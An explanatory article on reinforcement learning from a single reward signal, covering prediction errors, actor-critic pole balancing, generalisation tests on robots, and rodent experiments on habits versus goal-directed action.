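# Reinforcement learning from scalar reward in simple embodied agents, and what it generalises to

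## How an agent learns from a single reward number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent may be a robot, a program that moves through a simulated maze or, in psychology, an animal. After each action it receives one number, the reward, which is higher the better things have gone. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program learns to imitate answers that a knowledgeable person has supplied.

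The method suits agents with bodies because it is easy to measure how far a robot has walked, but very hard to write down the correct movement for every joint at every instant. It is less clear what the robot has learned when the reward goes up. That tends to show only when something changes, such as the floor, the lighting, the strength of a leg or the place the robot is supposed to reach.

### The loop, and what a body adds to it

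Learning runs in a loop. The agent takes in an observation and chooses an action, and the surroundings return a new observation and a reward. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a small four-legged robot on which each part of the loop is easy to see. Its observation is a list of 24 numbers: the angles of eight joints, the speeds at which those joints are turning, the rotation and acceleration of the torso, and two numbers for the direction in which it ought to go. Its action is a list of eight numbers, one target position for each hip and knee. An overhead camera tracks a marker on the robot's torso, and from the marker's position a computer works out the reward:

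r = (p_now − p_before) · u

Here p is the robot's position on the floor and u is an arrow of length one that points in the desired direction. Moving two centimetres in that direction earns a reward of 0.02, a step sideways earns nothing, and a step backwards earns a negative reward. The reward doesn't show which leg moved well. When the robot strays more than 30 centimetres from the centre of its arena, the arrow turns to point back at the centre, so the robot walks back and forth without anyone having to carry it to the start.

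By convention, "the agent" is only the part that chooses actions. The motors, sensors and reward calculation all count as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. A loose screw or an overheated motor therefore counts as a change in the environment.

The physical world keeps changing while an agent chooses an action, but most of the simulated tasks on which researchers compare learning algorithms stay still until the agent acts, as a chess position does. For *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that watches a video game through a camera and works the joystick with motors. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after a signal appears on the screen, not counting any time a neural network takes to choose the action. The agent runs at 30 frames per second, so the game has moved on by about five frames when the joystick responds.

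Each action also determines what the agent senses next, including where its next attempt begins. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) trained a home-built robot arm to put a cube in a tray and take it out again. The arm learned from human demonstrations, all of which started with it in its home position. When it practised on its own, each attempt started wherever the previous one had ended, and the policy for placing the cube failed in all five attempts. Sending the arm home between attempts fixed the problem. Although this arm did not learn from reward, an agent that does faces the same difficulty.

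Each attempt also uses up time, joint movement and human help, all of which Telrandhe and Sharma logged. In their first unattended session, which lasted ten minutes, five of eleven attempts failed, and those five took 242 of the 434 seconds the arm spent carrying out a policy. Training from reward can need far more attempts than that. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that eight million training steps with a simulated four-legged body took about five hours on a computer and would take about 111 hours on a real robot. The same work also trained a separate policy for recovering from danger, and the simulated body fell 17,723 times in the first two million steps of that training, equivalent to some 28 hours of robot time. Unlike simulated falls, real ones damage the robot. Lupu and colleagues list ground impacts, joint loads and accumulated stress as main causes of the mechanical failures they saw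 while developing the Open Ant. When a leg broke during one experiment, perhaps because a screw was missing, they repaired it within ten minutes.

### Return, policy and value

An agent that pursued only the next reward would fail at anything that takes time. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

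The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. At γ = 0.9, the third reward is multiplied by 0.81 and the tenth by about 0.39. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy, and the value of an action is defined in the same way. Value can differ greatly from reward. For example, the last step before a doorway may earn no reward but still have a high value, because the reward lies just beyond the doorway. Value also depends on the policy, so the same spot on a narrow ledge has a lower value for an agent that often stumbles.

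The standard theory also assumes the Markov property, which means that the present situation contains everything about the past that affects the future. Real sensors seldom provide that much information. For instance, the Open Ant's 24 numbers do not include the robot's position in the arena.

An agent has to try actions before it can compare them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, gives the example of an agent that always takes the same action in a given situation. It sees only that action's rewards, so it learns nothing about the alternatives and has no basis for improving. To explore, it has to give up some reward now to find out whether other actions yield more. A common but crude solution is for the agent to pick an action at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise take the one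 with the highest estimated value.

Lupu and colleagues tried two algorithms on the Open Ant. The simpler one had eight ready-made leg movements to choose from, and with ε set at 0.255 it picked one at random about a quarter of the time. The other began with 2,000 steps of purely random movement, which took roughly four minutes. The researchers cut this from the usual 5,000 steps partly because random movements can damage the robot.

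### The prediction error

Nobody hands the agent its values, so it has to estimate them. The obvious way is to finish an attempt, add up the rewards and move the old estimate some way towards the total. This is the Monte Carlo method, and its drawback is that the agent must wait for the end. A robot that walks to and fro indefinitely never gets there. Temporal-difference learning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton, needs only a single step. It rests on a quantity called the prediction error, written δ (delta):

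δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the agent's estimate for the situation it has just left. The sum r + γV(next) is a second estimate of the same thing, made one step later, and it is the better of the two because it includes a reward that has really arrived. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than the agent's estimate, and if it is negative, worse. The agent then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α (alpha) of the error:

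V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

A corridor of three cells illustrates the rule. The agent enters at A, walks through B and C, and leaves. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving C and nothing before that. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let all values start at 0. The value outside the corridor stays at 0 because no reward follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
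| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

On the first pass, the steps out of A and B produce no error, because there is no reward and the next cell has a value of 0. Leaving C produces an error of 1, and half of that is added to C's value, raising it to 0.5. On the second pass, the step from B to C gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so B's value rises to 0.225 although the agent has never received a reward there. A's value first rises on the third pass. With more passes, the values of A, B and C approach their true returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

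In this corridor the Monte Carlo method would have been quicker. After a single pass it would have moved all three values halfway to their targets, to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. Its advantage shrinks when outcomes vary between attempts, because a full return includes the randomness of every step. According to Gammelli and colleagues, temporal-difference learning reduces variance but introduces some bias, because it relies on estimates that may be wrong.

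After the third pass, the agent has kept only three numbers from its experience, the values of A, B and C. It has not stored the size of the reward, so a value of 0.875 for C could come from three encounters with a reward of 1 or from a great many with a reward of 0.875. It also has not stored that B follows A or that C follows B.

In the corridor, the agent has only one possible action. When it has several, it can keep a value for each action in each cell and correct that value using the same kind of error. Two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, differ only in the value they use for the next situation. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, while SARSA, the simpler algorithm on the Open Ant, uses the value of the action the agent actually chooses. Other methods combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates values.

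A table also becomes useless when there are too many situations to list, as there are for a robot with 24 continuous readings. A neural network or a simpler function then replaces it. The function has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are situations, so correcting the value of one situation also shifts the values of similar ones. This lets the agent act sensibly in situations it has never met, though whether it does the right thing depends on which similarities the function has learned.

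### Learning with and without a model

The corridor agent's learning is model-free. It adjusts its values from the rewards it receives and never learns to predict what its actions lead to. A model-based agent learns such predictions and uses them to choose its actions or to train a policy. A model of the corridor would consist of four facts: A leads to B, B leads to C, C leads outside, and the last step gives a reward of 1. An agent with this model could calculate the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 without taking another step through the corridor.

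The two kinds of agent respond differently when the reward disappears. Suppose that after the third pass, leaving C gives no reward. An agent with a model needs to find this out only once. It replaces the 1 with a 0 and recalculates, and every value drops to 0. The model-free agent has to walk the corridor again, and on its first walk only C's value falls, to 0.44. B's rises from 0.45 to 0.62 and A's from 0.10 to 0.25, because each moves towards a neighbour whose value is still high. A's value rises for two more passes before it falls. Psychologists look for the same lag in animals by making a reward unwanted after training, a procedure known as outcome devaluation.

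A model has to be roughly right to be useful, and the physics of feet on a floor is hard to predict. A model-free agent avoids that task, but it can need more experience because it has no model to practise inside. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites DayDreamer, a system that learns a model from a real four-legged robot's experience and trains the policy on imagined sequences of events. The robot learned to right itself, stand and walk in one hour. The Open Ant also took about an hour to learn to walk with SARSA, a model-free method, but it reached only 2 to 4 centimetres per second and did not have to learn to get up. The robots and tasks differ too much for these results to show which method learns faster.

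"Model-free" describes the learning procedure. A table of three numbers is too small to hold a model of the environment, but a large neural network could hold one. Experiments have to determine whether training by reward alone ever produces anything like a model in such a network.

### Testing an agent under changed conditions

Researchers test what an agent has learned by changing its conditions and observing its behaviour. In *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the usual form of this test, which they call zero-shot policy transfer. It measures how well an agent trained in one set of conditions performs in another, with no further training there and no data from there beforehand. An agent with some memory may still adjust its behaviour during a single attempt, as long as it is not trained further.

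The score can be the average return in the new conditions, or the gap between that return and the return in training. The gap alone can mislead, since a policy that does badly everywhere has a very small gap.

Conditions can change in several ways. For the first four, Kirk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car:

- The layout is new. The car drives in a different city.
- The appearance is new. Rain or darkness alters what the cameras pick up, while the streets stay where they were.
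- The dynamics are new, meaning the way the body and surroundings respond to an action. On a different road surface the same pressure on the brake has another effect.
- The reward is new. The car has to make a different journey, and it needs some indication of the destination, since no policy could otherwise know where to go.
- Cues that agreed in training now conflict. Suppose the way out of a building was always at the brightly lit end of the hall. An agent that had learned to head for the exit and one that had learned to head for the light would have earned exactly the same rewards. Move the lamp to the other end and they walk in opposite directions.

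In the last case, the agent may walk as well as before but towards the wrong thing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Both this and incompetence can produce a low return, so someone has to look at where the agent went to tell them apart.

Small changes in conditions can affect how well a policy works. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies on a simulated copy of the Open Ant, picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres per second, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes without further learning. All ten walked in the right direction, but their order changed, and the fastest policy in simulation came sixth on the real robot. Javed and colleagues found with their joystick robot that even a small shift between learning and use can make performance much worse. They conclude that a robot should keep learning after it starts work. A zero-shot test deliberately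 prevents further learning, so a poor score shows that the old policy does not fit the new conditions, but not how quickly the robot could learn a better one.

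## A cart that learns to balance a pole

*Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes an early agent that learned a physical task from reward alone. The agent learned to push a simulated cart so that a pole hinged to its top stayed up. It combines an actor, which chooses the pushes, with a critic, which estimates values. Each part keeps one adjustable number for each of 162 situations, so everything the agent learns would fit on a sheet of paper. Many later learners, including some that control walking robots, also combine an actor with a critic, but this agent is small enough that a person can work out by hand what it has learned and where it should fail.

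### The task

The cart runs along a straight track. Sensors measure the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. At each step the actor must push the cart left or right, always with the same force, so the pole never stays upright for long without a correction. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto ran the same learner at fifty steps a second, with a one-metre pole weighing 100 grams, a track 4.8 metres long and a force of 10 newtons.

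The actor and critic work with ranges rather than exact readings. They divide the cart's position into three ranges, its velocity into three, the pole's angle into six and its angular speed into three, which makes 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations, or boxes. The middle range of positions, for example, extends 0.8 metres either side of the centre. At any moment the cart and pole are in exactly one box, and the agent treats everything inside that box as the same situation.

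The reward is −1 when the pole falls or the cart hits an end of the track, and 0 at every other step. A failure ends the trial. The cart then returns to the middle with the pole upright, and the agent keeps what it has learned.

Such a signal makes it hard to tell which push was at fault. If the cart is too near the right-hand end of the track, it has to push right for a moment to tip the pole to the left, and then follow the pole leftwards. The first push is correct even though it takes the cart closer to the end. The last few pushes before a pole falls may also have been the best ones available.

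Discounting gives the agent a reason to delay failure. With γ at 0.95, failure on the next step gives a return of −1, failure on the twentieth step −0.38 and failure on the hundredth −0.006. Without discounting, all three would give −1, and the agent would gain nothing by lasting longer unless it never failed.

### The earlier BOXES program

The boxes came from a program called Boxes, which Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had tried on a similar task in the 1960s. Politis and Licata (1983) explain how it works in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*. Each box holds one instruction, left or right, which the program initially sets at random. A clock for each box measures the time from when the cart and pole enter it until the pole falls. The program then reverses the instruction in every box it used, runs another trial, and for each box keeps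 whichever instruction led to the longer survival.

BOXES learns only from complete trials, much like the Monte Carlo method. Politis and Licata note that it learns more slowly as it improves, because it changes its instructions only after a failure.

*Learning by State Recurrence Detection* (Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, 1987) summarised the results of both programs. BOXES balanced the pole for 72,000 steps after 600 trials. The actor and critic of Barto and colleagues balanced it for more than 60,000 steps, or twenty minutes at fifty steps a second, within 100 trials. These figures come from separate simulations, so they are only roughly comparable. Barto also simulated BOXES, and according to Politis and Licata that version lasted 4,000 steps on average after about 100 trials, roughly a fifteenth as long as the actor and critic with the same amount of practice.

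### What the actor and critic do at each step

The actor stores a weight w for each box, and the critic stores a value V. Each box also has an eligibility trace e, a number that records how recently the agent acted in that box and which way it pushed. In the form that Politis and Licata give, with a fading rate of 0.9 as an example, one step goes like this:

1. The actor takes the weight of the current box and adds a random number. If the sum is zero or more, it pushes right, and otherwise left. All weights start at 0, so the first pushes are coin tosses.
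2. Every trace shrinks to nine-tenths of its size. The trace of the current box then gains 0.1 for a push to the right or loses 0.1 for a push to the left.
3. The cart and pole move, and the critic calculates the prediction error δ. After a failure there is no next box, so V(next) is 0.
4. The critic corrects the values of recently visited boxes in proportion to δ, using a second set of traces that record only recency.
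5. The actor corrects every weight by the rule w ← w + αδe, where α is its step size.

Suppose the agent has already failed several times. The critic now gives a value of −0.8 to a box in which the pole leans far to the right, and −0.1 to a neighbouring box in which it leans only slightly. From the slight lean the agent pushes left, which is a mistake, and the pole tips into the far lean. With γ at 0.95, the prediction error is

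δ = 0 + 0.95 × (−0.8) − (−0.1) = −0.66

The reward was 0, but the actor still receives a clear negative signal. The trace for the slight lean is −0.1 because the push was to the left. Multiplying the signal by the trace gives a positive number, so the weight rises and the agent becomes more likely to push right when the pole is in that slight lean.

If the agent brings the pole back from the far lean to the slight one, the error is 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.8, or about +0.71. The agent therefore learns from successful recoveries, even though no reward in this task is above zero. If the pole falls from the far lean, the error is only −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. The critic had already predicted most of that loss, so little of it is attributed to the final push.

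The traces alone would not reach far back. A trace fades to about 35 per cent of its strength after ten steps (a fifth of a second), and to half a per cent after a second. The critic extends this reach by moving value backwards, as in the earlier corridor example. A box that often leads to bad boxes acquires a low value, and merely entering it then produces a negative error.

The critic eases a problem that Selfridge and colleagues call the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. A walker on a flat summit has no slope to follow. Similarly, if the only signal is whether the pole has fallen, small improvements in balancing may not change it. The critic's estimates can reflect those improvements, so the actor can learn from them.

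### How much the critic contributes

Rosen and colleagues measured the critic's contribution by running the actor with and without it. Each version had ten runs of up to 100 trials, and a trial ended at failure or after 500,000 steps. After 100 trials, the actor alone lasted 1,578 steps on average. With the critic it lasted 131,297, about 83 times as long. This second average may not describe a typical run, because a few runs that reached the limit would raise it a lot. For example, two runs at 500,000 steps and eight at about 39,000 would give the same average.

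Rosen and colleagues proposed a way to get a signal before the pole falls without a critic. Their rule strengthens a push whenever the system later returns to the same box, with more credit for a quick return. An actor with this rule and no critic reached an average of 400,736 steps, three times the result with the critic. The rule works because a balanced pole rocks back and forth, so returning to the same box is a sign of success. Rosen and colleagues suggest reversing the rule for tasks where the agent has to get somewhere, since going round in circles is then a sign of failure. The critic doesn't depend on an assumption about whether returning is good or bad, because it learns from failures which boxes are bad.

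When Politis and Licata wrote their own version, they found an error in the original University of Massachusetts program. Once they had corrected it, the agent could not learn at all, because the pole reached its limit within a single step. They solved the problem by replacing the 0.25-metre pole with a 10-metre one, which falls much more slowly. In a typical run after that, the agent passed 10,000 steps on its 28th trial. They write that shorter steps would also have worked. Selfridge and colleagues ran the learning rule successfully with a one-metre pole, so the failure does not count against the rule. It does show that learning cannot help an agent that acts too seldom to affect the outcome.

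All of these carts were simulated. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) connected the 1983 learner to a real pendulum, and it improved with practice. They knew of no earlier case of a reinforcement learner controlling a real inverted pendulum while learning in real time.

### Evaluation and instruction

The prediction error is an evaluation ("that went badly") rather than an instruction ("push left"). Earlier, Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith had built a pole balancer that learned by instruction, imitating a controller that could already balance the pole. Politis and Licata call these two methods learning with a critic and learning with a teacher. They prefer the critic for engineering because a teacher has to know the correct response to each input, while a critic only has to observe whether the output is changing in the right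 direction.

Even with only two possible pushes, a bad outcome after pushing right does not show that pushing left was correct. Both pushes may be bad if the pole is already falling, or fine if it is nearly upright. The outcome also depends partly on what the agent did next. The actor therefore shifts its probabilities only a little each time, so that evidence builds up over many visits to a state. When there are more actions to choose from, evaluating one of them does much less to narrow down which is correct.

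### The policy-gradient rule

Later actor-critic systems usually change the policy with a rule that follows from calculus:

w ← w + α × A × (slope of log p(action) with respect to w)

A is the advantage, or how much better the chosen action turned out than the value of the situation. The prediction error δ is a one-step estimate of it. The slope is the direction to change w that makes the chosen action more probable. A positive advantage therefore makes that action more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

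Take a single box with two pushes, and let the probability of going right be

p(right) = σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not a trace. The function σ turns any weight into a probability between 0 and 1. For this policy the slope is 1 − p(right) after a push to the right, and −p(right) after a push to the left.

The weight w starts at 0, so p(right) is 0.5. The agent goes right, the advantage is −1 and the step size is 0.5. The change in w is 0.5 × (−1) × (1 − 0.5) = −0.25, which lowers p(right) to 0.44. If the agent goes right again with the same advantage, w falls by a further 0.28 and p(right) drops to 0.37. If the agent had instead gone left on the first step, with an advantage of −1, w would have risen to 0.25 and p(right) to 0.56.

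Subtracting the value matters when all rewards have the same sign. A later version of the pole task gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so every return is positive. If the agent used the return instead of the advantage, it would make every push it tried more probable, including the harmful ones. It would then have to rely on good pushes gaining more probability than bad ones over a long period. With a critic, a return of 40 where the agent expected 50 gives an advantage of −10, so the push becomes less probable.

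The subtraction does not bias the rule. If p stands for p(right), the slope is 1 − p when the agent goes right, which has probability p, and −p when it goes left, which has probability 1 − p. The average slope is therefore p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. So subtracting the same number from the result of either push leaves the average change in w unchanged, and it can make the individual changes much less erratic.

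The 1983 rule is close to the policy-gradient rule. Its trace is also positive for a push to the right and negative for a push to the left, and it multiplies the trace by the prediction error. The main difference is that the policy-gradient rule makes only a tiny change after an action that was already almost certain, while the 1983 rule makes the same size of change however strongly the actor favours one push.

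### What happened when the cart or pole changed

Selfridge and colleagues trained the agent until it balanced the pole for 10,000 steps, a little over three minutes, then changed the physics and let it keep learning. They counted how many times it failed before it reached 10,000 steps again.

| Change | Failures with no earlier training | Failures in earlier training | Further failures after the change |
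|---|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 68 | 20 |
| Pole one-third shorter and lighter | 119 | 67 | 6 |
| Track shortened from 4.8 to 2 metres, in three stages | more than 250 | 64 | 18 |

An agent that could already balance the standard pole adapted much faster than a new one could learn. For the heavy pole, though, this saves failures only if the earlier training isn't counted, because the 68 failures in that training and the 20 in adapting add up to slightly more than the 86 a new agent needed. For the short pole and short track, training on the standard task first took fewer failures in total. A likely reason is that the correct push in most boxes stays the same, and the agent can discover it more easily when the pole falls slowly or the ends of the track are far away.

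These figures measure further learning, not zero-shot transfer. Performance was worse immediately after a change, and it dropped when the pole became heavier. In another test, Selfridge and colleagues changed the two forces from 10 newtons each way to 12 one way and 8 the other, roughly as if someone had tilted the track. An agent trained on one tilt did not work well on the opposite tilt, but after several rounds of retraining on each, it could balance the pole on both without failing. None of its four measurements showed the direction of the tilt, so a single set of weights must have been good enough for both.

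They also changed the reward, adding a penalty one-tenth the size of the penalty for failure whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical. After more learning, the share of time the agent spent in that range fell from 22 per cent to 8 per cent. A larger penalty reduced the share further, but it also made the penalty for failure relatively smaller, and the agent dropped the pole or hit the stops more often.

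### Boxes the agent has never visited

Nobody in these experiments tested the trained agent from unusual starting positions, but we can work out what would happen from the rules. The agent corrects a box's weight only if it has recently been in that box. A box it has never visited still has a weight and a value of 0, so the agent's first push there is equally likely to go left or right, even if it has mastered every neighbouring box.

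This gap becomes harder to fill as the agent improves. Every trial starts in the middle of the track with the pole upright, and a good balancer stays near there, so it stops visiting the outer boxes. If someone then placed the cart near an end of the track with the pole swinging fast, the agent could rely only on what it had learned from its early failures.

The table does generalise within a box. Carts 0.7 metres left and 0.7 metres right of centre are in the same range, so whatever the agent learns in one position applies in the other. But nothing it learns at 0.79 metres applies at 0.81 metres, because the designers put a boundary between them and so treated them as different situations.

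### Sharing what the agent learns between situations

When a function replaces the table, each correction also affects other situations. The simplest case has one weight k for all angles:

p(right) = σ(k × lean)

Lean is the pole's angle in degrees, positive to the right, and k starts at 0. At a lean of 2 degrees the agent pushes right, with an advantage of +1 and a step size of 0.5. The slope now includes the lean, so k rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. This raises the probability of pushing right at 2 degrees to 0.73. At 4 degrees, a lean the agent may never have reached, the probability is 0.88. At 2 degrees to the left, it falls to 0.27. This is also an improvement, because a pole that leans left needs a push to the left.

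The same spreading can do harm. The function above ignores the cart's position, so the agent would also push right when the pole leans right and the cart is about to hit the right-hand stop. Adding the position as an input lets the agent learn the exception, but corrections near the stop then change what it does in the middle of the track, where the old pushes were good. A table does not have this problem, since no two boxes share a weight.

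Experiments with the pole show both effects. Hu and Fellman (1994) let related states share what the agent learned, and learning time in simulation fell to about a third. Rosen and colleagues cite a system by Margaret Connell and Paul Utgoff that estimated how good a new state was from known states nearby. It learned the task in 16 trials, though they had built in some prior information. Rosen and colleagues also cite Charles Anderson, one of the three researchers behind the 1983 learner, who replaced the ready-made boxes with neural networks. That system needed 10,000 trials on average to balance the pole for 7,000 steps. Anderson's networks had to learn from failure signals which situations call for different pushes, as well as which way to push, while the boxes had already separated those situations.

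### A motor wired backwards

Selfridge and colleagues made one push stronger than the other but did not swap left and right, so the effect of a full reversal has to be inferred from the learning rule. All four sensors would still give sensible readings, and the boxes would still represent the same states. But wherever the agent had learned to push right, the cart would now go left. The trained agent would move the cart the wrong way almost every time, while an untrained agent moves it the correct way about half the time by chance, so the trained agent would probably drop the pole sooner.

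Further learning could correct this, though slowly at first under the policy-gradient rule. Suppose a box has a weight of 3, so that p(right) is 0.95. After the reversal, a push to the right has an advantage of −1 and a push to the left +1. With a step size of 0.5, a visit to the box lowers the weight by 0.045 on average. For an untrained agent with a weight of 0, the average drop would be 0.25, more than five times as large. The trained agent learns more slowly because it rarely tries the push that would now help, and it makes tiny corrections after the push it usually makes.

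A network's first pushes would be just as wrong as a table's. The network might recover sooner, because each correction would carry over to similar states, whereas the table has to reverse its weights box by box. An agent that planned its pushes with a model that predicts the cart's motion could recover faster still. Because the track, the pole and the aim are unchanged, the model would need only one correction, to the direction in which each push moves the cart.

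## Rats and mice whose reward loses its value

Anyone can see what the pole balancer has learned by printing its 162 weights, but psychologists have to use a rat's behaviour to infer what it has learned. They teach the rat to act for food, change what the food is worth to it, and watch whether the action changes before the rat can relearn it. If the action changes, the rat must know something about what the action leads to. If it doesn't, the action may rest on a stored value, a number built up from past rewards with no record of which reward it came from.

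### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of rats once a day through a maze with many blind alleys. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found none until day 11. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* records that all three groups were hungry, so they did not differ in appetite. Over the first ten days, the rats that found no food improved a little but still made many errors. After a single meal in the maze on day 11, the third group's errors fell sharply. By day 12 these rats did as well as those fed there from the start, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the 1930 data.

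Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

Stored values alone do not easily produce the same result. In the three-cell corridor, a walk that ends without food gives a prediction error of 0 at every step, so ten such walks leave the values of A, B and C at 0. The first meal then raises only C's value, to 0.5. In the same way, an agent in a long maze would still have no preference at the early junctions on its next run. Eligibility traces like the pole balancer's would spread the credit over the whole run, but they would also strengthen wrong turns made on the way to the food, though somewhat less than the right ones.

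The result has another possible explanation. The unfed rats improved a little, so something about finishing the maze, perhaps getting out of it, may have been rewarding. If so, they could have had weak stored values by day 11, and the food may just have made them keener to act on those values. A better test would change the worth of one particular food without changing the animal's general eagerness.

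### Spoiling the food in another place

Outcome devaluation does this, provided that the experimenter spoils the food away from the place where the animal learned to earn it.

Suppose an animal has walked the corridor three times, so its stored values are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.875. Back in its home cage, it eats the same food and falls ill. Because it has not returned to the corridor, no prediction error has occurred there and all three values are unchanged. It will set off from A as readily as before until it has met the food in the corridor again. An animal with a model knows that the last step leads to this particular food, so it can lower all three values to 0 before taking a step.

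In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whatever they did. They then taught some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food, by letting them eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, the rats ate less of that food. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, those averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food. Both groups had been ill and had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. The rats must have connected the lever with the particular food it used to deliver.

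The test has to be run without food, because with food a stored value would soon produce the same result. The table follows C's stored value in two animals that have no model, one that still likes the food and one for which the food has become worthless.

| | Food still good | Food now worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| After one visit with no food | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| After one visit with food | 0.94 | 0.44 |

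If no food arrives, the value falls equally in both animals, so any difference in their behaviour must have another cause. If food does arrive, the values differ after a single visit, and an animal that knew nothing about outcomes would appear to have known about them from the start.

Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, ran both kinds of test on the same rats. In the test without food, one group pressed the lever for the devalued food about as readily as another lever. When the food returned, that group pressed the lever for the devalued food less. The second test also confirmed that the rats no longer wanted that food.

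Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on the outcome the animal expects and how much the animal currently wants that outcome. They call it a habit if the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value. These terms correspond roughly to model-based and model-free control, though an animal could pass the devaluation test without detailed planning.

### How practice turns an action into a habit

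A year after the 1981 experiments, Adams reported that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing after devaluation. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same change in mice whose heads they held still. Holding the head still would let researchers follow individual brain cells under a microscope as a habit forms.

The mice had two levers. Pressing one sounded a tone and delivered a drop of diluted chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink, and pressing the other did nothing. At first every press of the working lever earned a drop. Later the mice moved to a variable-interval schedule, in which a drop becomes available after an unpredictable wait, averaging 30 seconds in this experiment, and the next press collects it. A mouse on this schedule can earn only about 120 drops an hour, however fast it presses. Such schedules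 encourage habits, probably because pressing faster earns the animal so little extra. One group trained on this schedule for an hour a day over two days, and the other did so over seven.

Before each test, the 27 mice drank as much as they liked for 45 minutes. On one day they drank the flavour they had earned in training, and on another day the other flavour, which made them equally full without reducing the value of the earned one. They then had ten minutes with the levers and no rewards. Mice with two days of practice pressed much less after filling up on the earned flavour (p < 0.0001), while mice with seven days pressed about equally after either flavour (p = 0.63). The difference between the groups was highly significant.

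In another test, a mouse received a drop after every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait. A mouse that never pressed would have received 180 drops in the hour. The mice with long training pressed more than the others and got fewer drops. This test is weaker evidence about outcome knowledge than the first, because the mice experienced the new rule for an hour and could have adjusted stored values during that time. But it shows that a well-practised action can persist even when it reduces how much food the animal gets.

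Manusky and colleagues also silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier experiments had linked to habits. They used a virus to give cells there an artificial receptor, so that a drug would quieten them during the tests. With these cells silenced, mice with seven days of training again pressed less for the flavour they had just filled up on (p = 0.015). Control mice given the same training and drug did not. The long-trained mice must therefore still have known what the lever produced, even though that knowledge no longer affected their pressing. This experiment is not an independent repeat of the first, because some of its control mice are also among the 27.

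### Two systems that compete by uncertainty

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation for why practice can make an animal worse at getting what it wants. In their account, two systems in the brain estimate how good each action is. One, in the prefrontal cortex, searches ahead through a learned model, while the other, in the dorsolateral striatum, looks up stored values. Each estimate comes with a measure of its uncertainty, and the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action.

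A model makes better use of scarce experience. One walk through the corridor supplies all four facts needed to calculate the true value of A, 0.81, whereas the stored value of A is only 0.10 after three walks and 0.77 after ten. But searching ahead introduces errors that practice does not remove. A real animal has limited time and memory, so it has to take short cuts, and the errors build up with each step of the search. If they put the model's answer off by about 0.05, the stored value is the better guide to A from the tenth walk onwards.

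In the 2005 proposal, each system estimates its uncertainty largely from how much relevant experience it has had, because it can't measure its error directly. This is why animals keep working for devalued food after long training. Ten good meals have made the stored value look reliable, and an illness in the home cage doesn't change that, so the stored-value system stays in control even though its value is now wrong.

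The proposal also predicts which actions turn into habits first. A rat at the food tray is one step from eating, so the search is short and accurate, and its visits to the tray should stay goal-directed longer than its lever presses. Training with two levers that deliver different foods should also delay habits, because the rat has to learn more stored values from the same amount of practice.

Manusky and colleagues' silencing result fits well. If the drug puts the stored values out of action, control should return to the model.

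### Reward rate and the number of rewards

Hu and colleagues trained rats on two levers that appeared one at a time. One lever delivered food pellets and the other a vanilla sugar solution. For some rats the wait between rewards averaged 15 seconds, and for others it rose over the first few days to 90 seconds. After 15 sessions the researchers used lithium chloride to make one of the foods unwanted, then tested the rats without reward. In a further experiment they changed how long each lever stayed available, so that rats on the fast schedule now got far fewer rewards in total than rats on the slow schedule. Each group had 12 rats.

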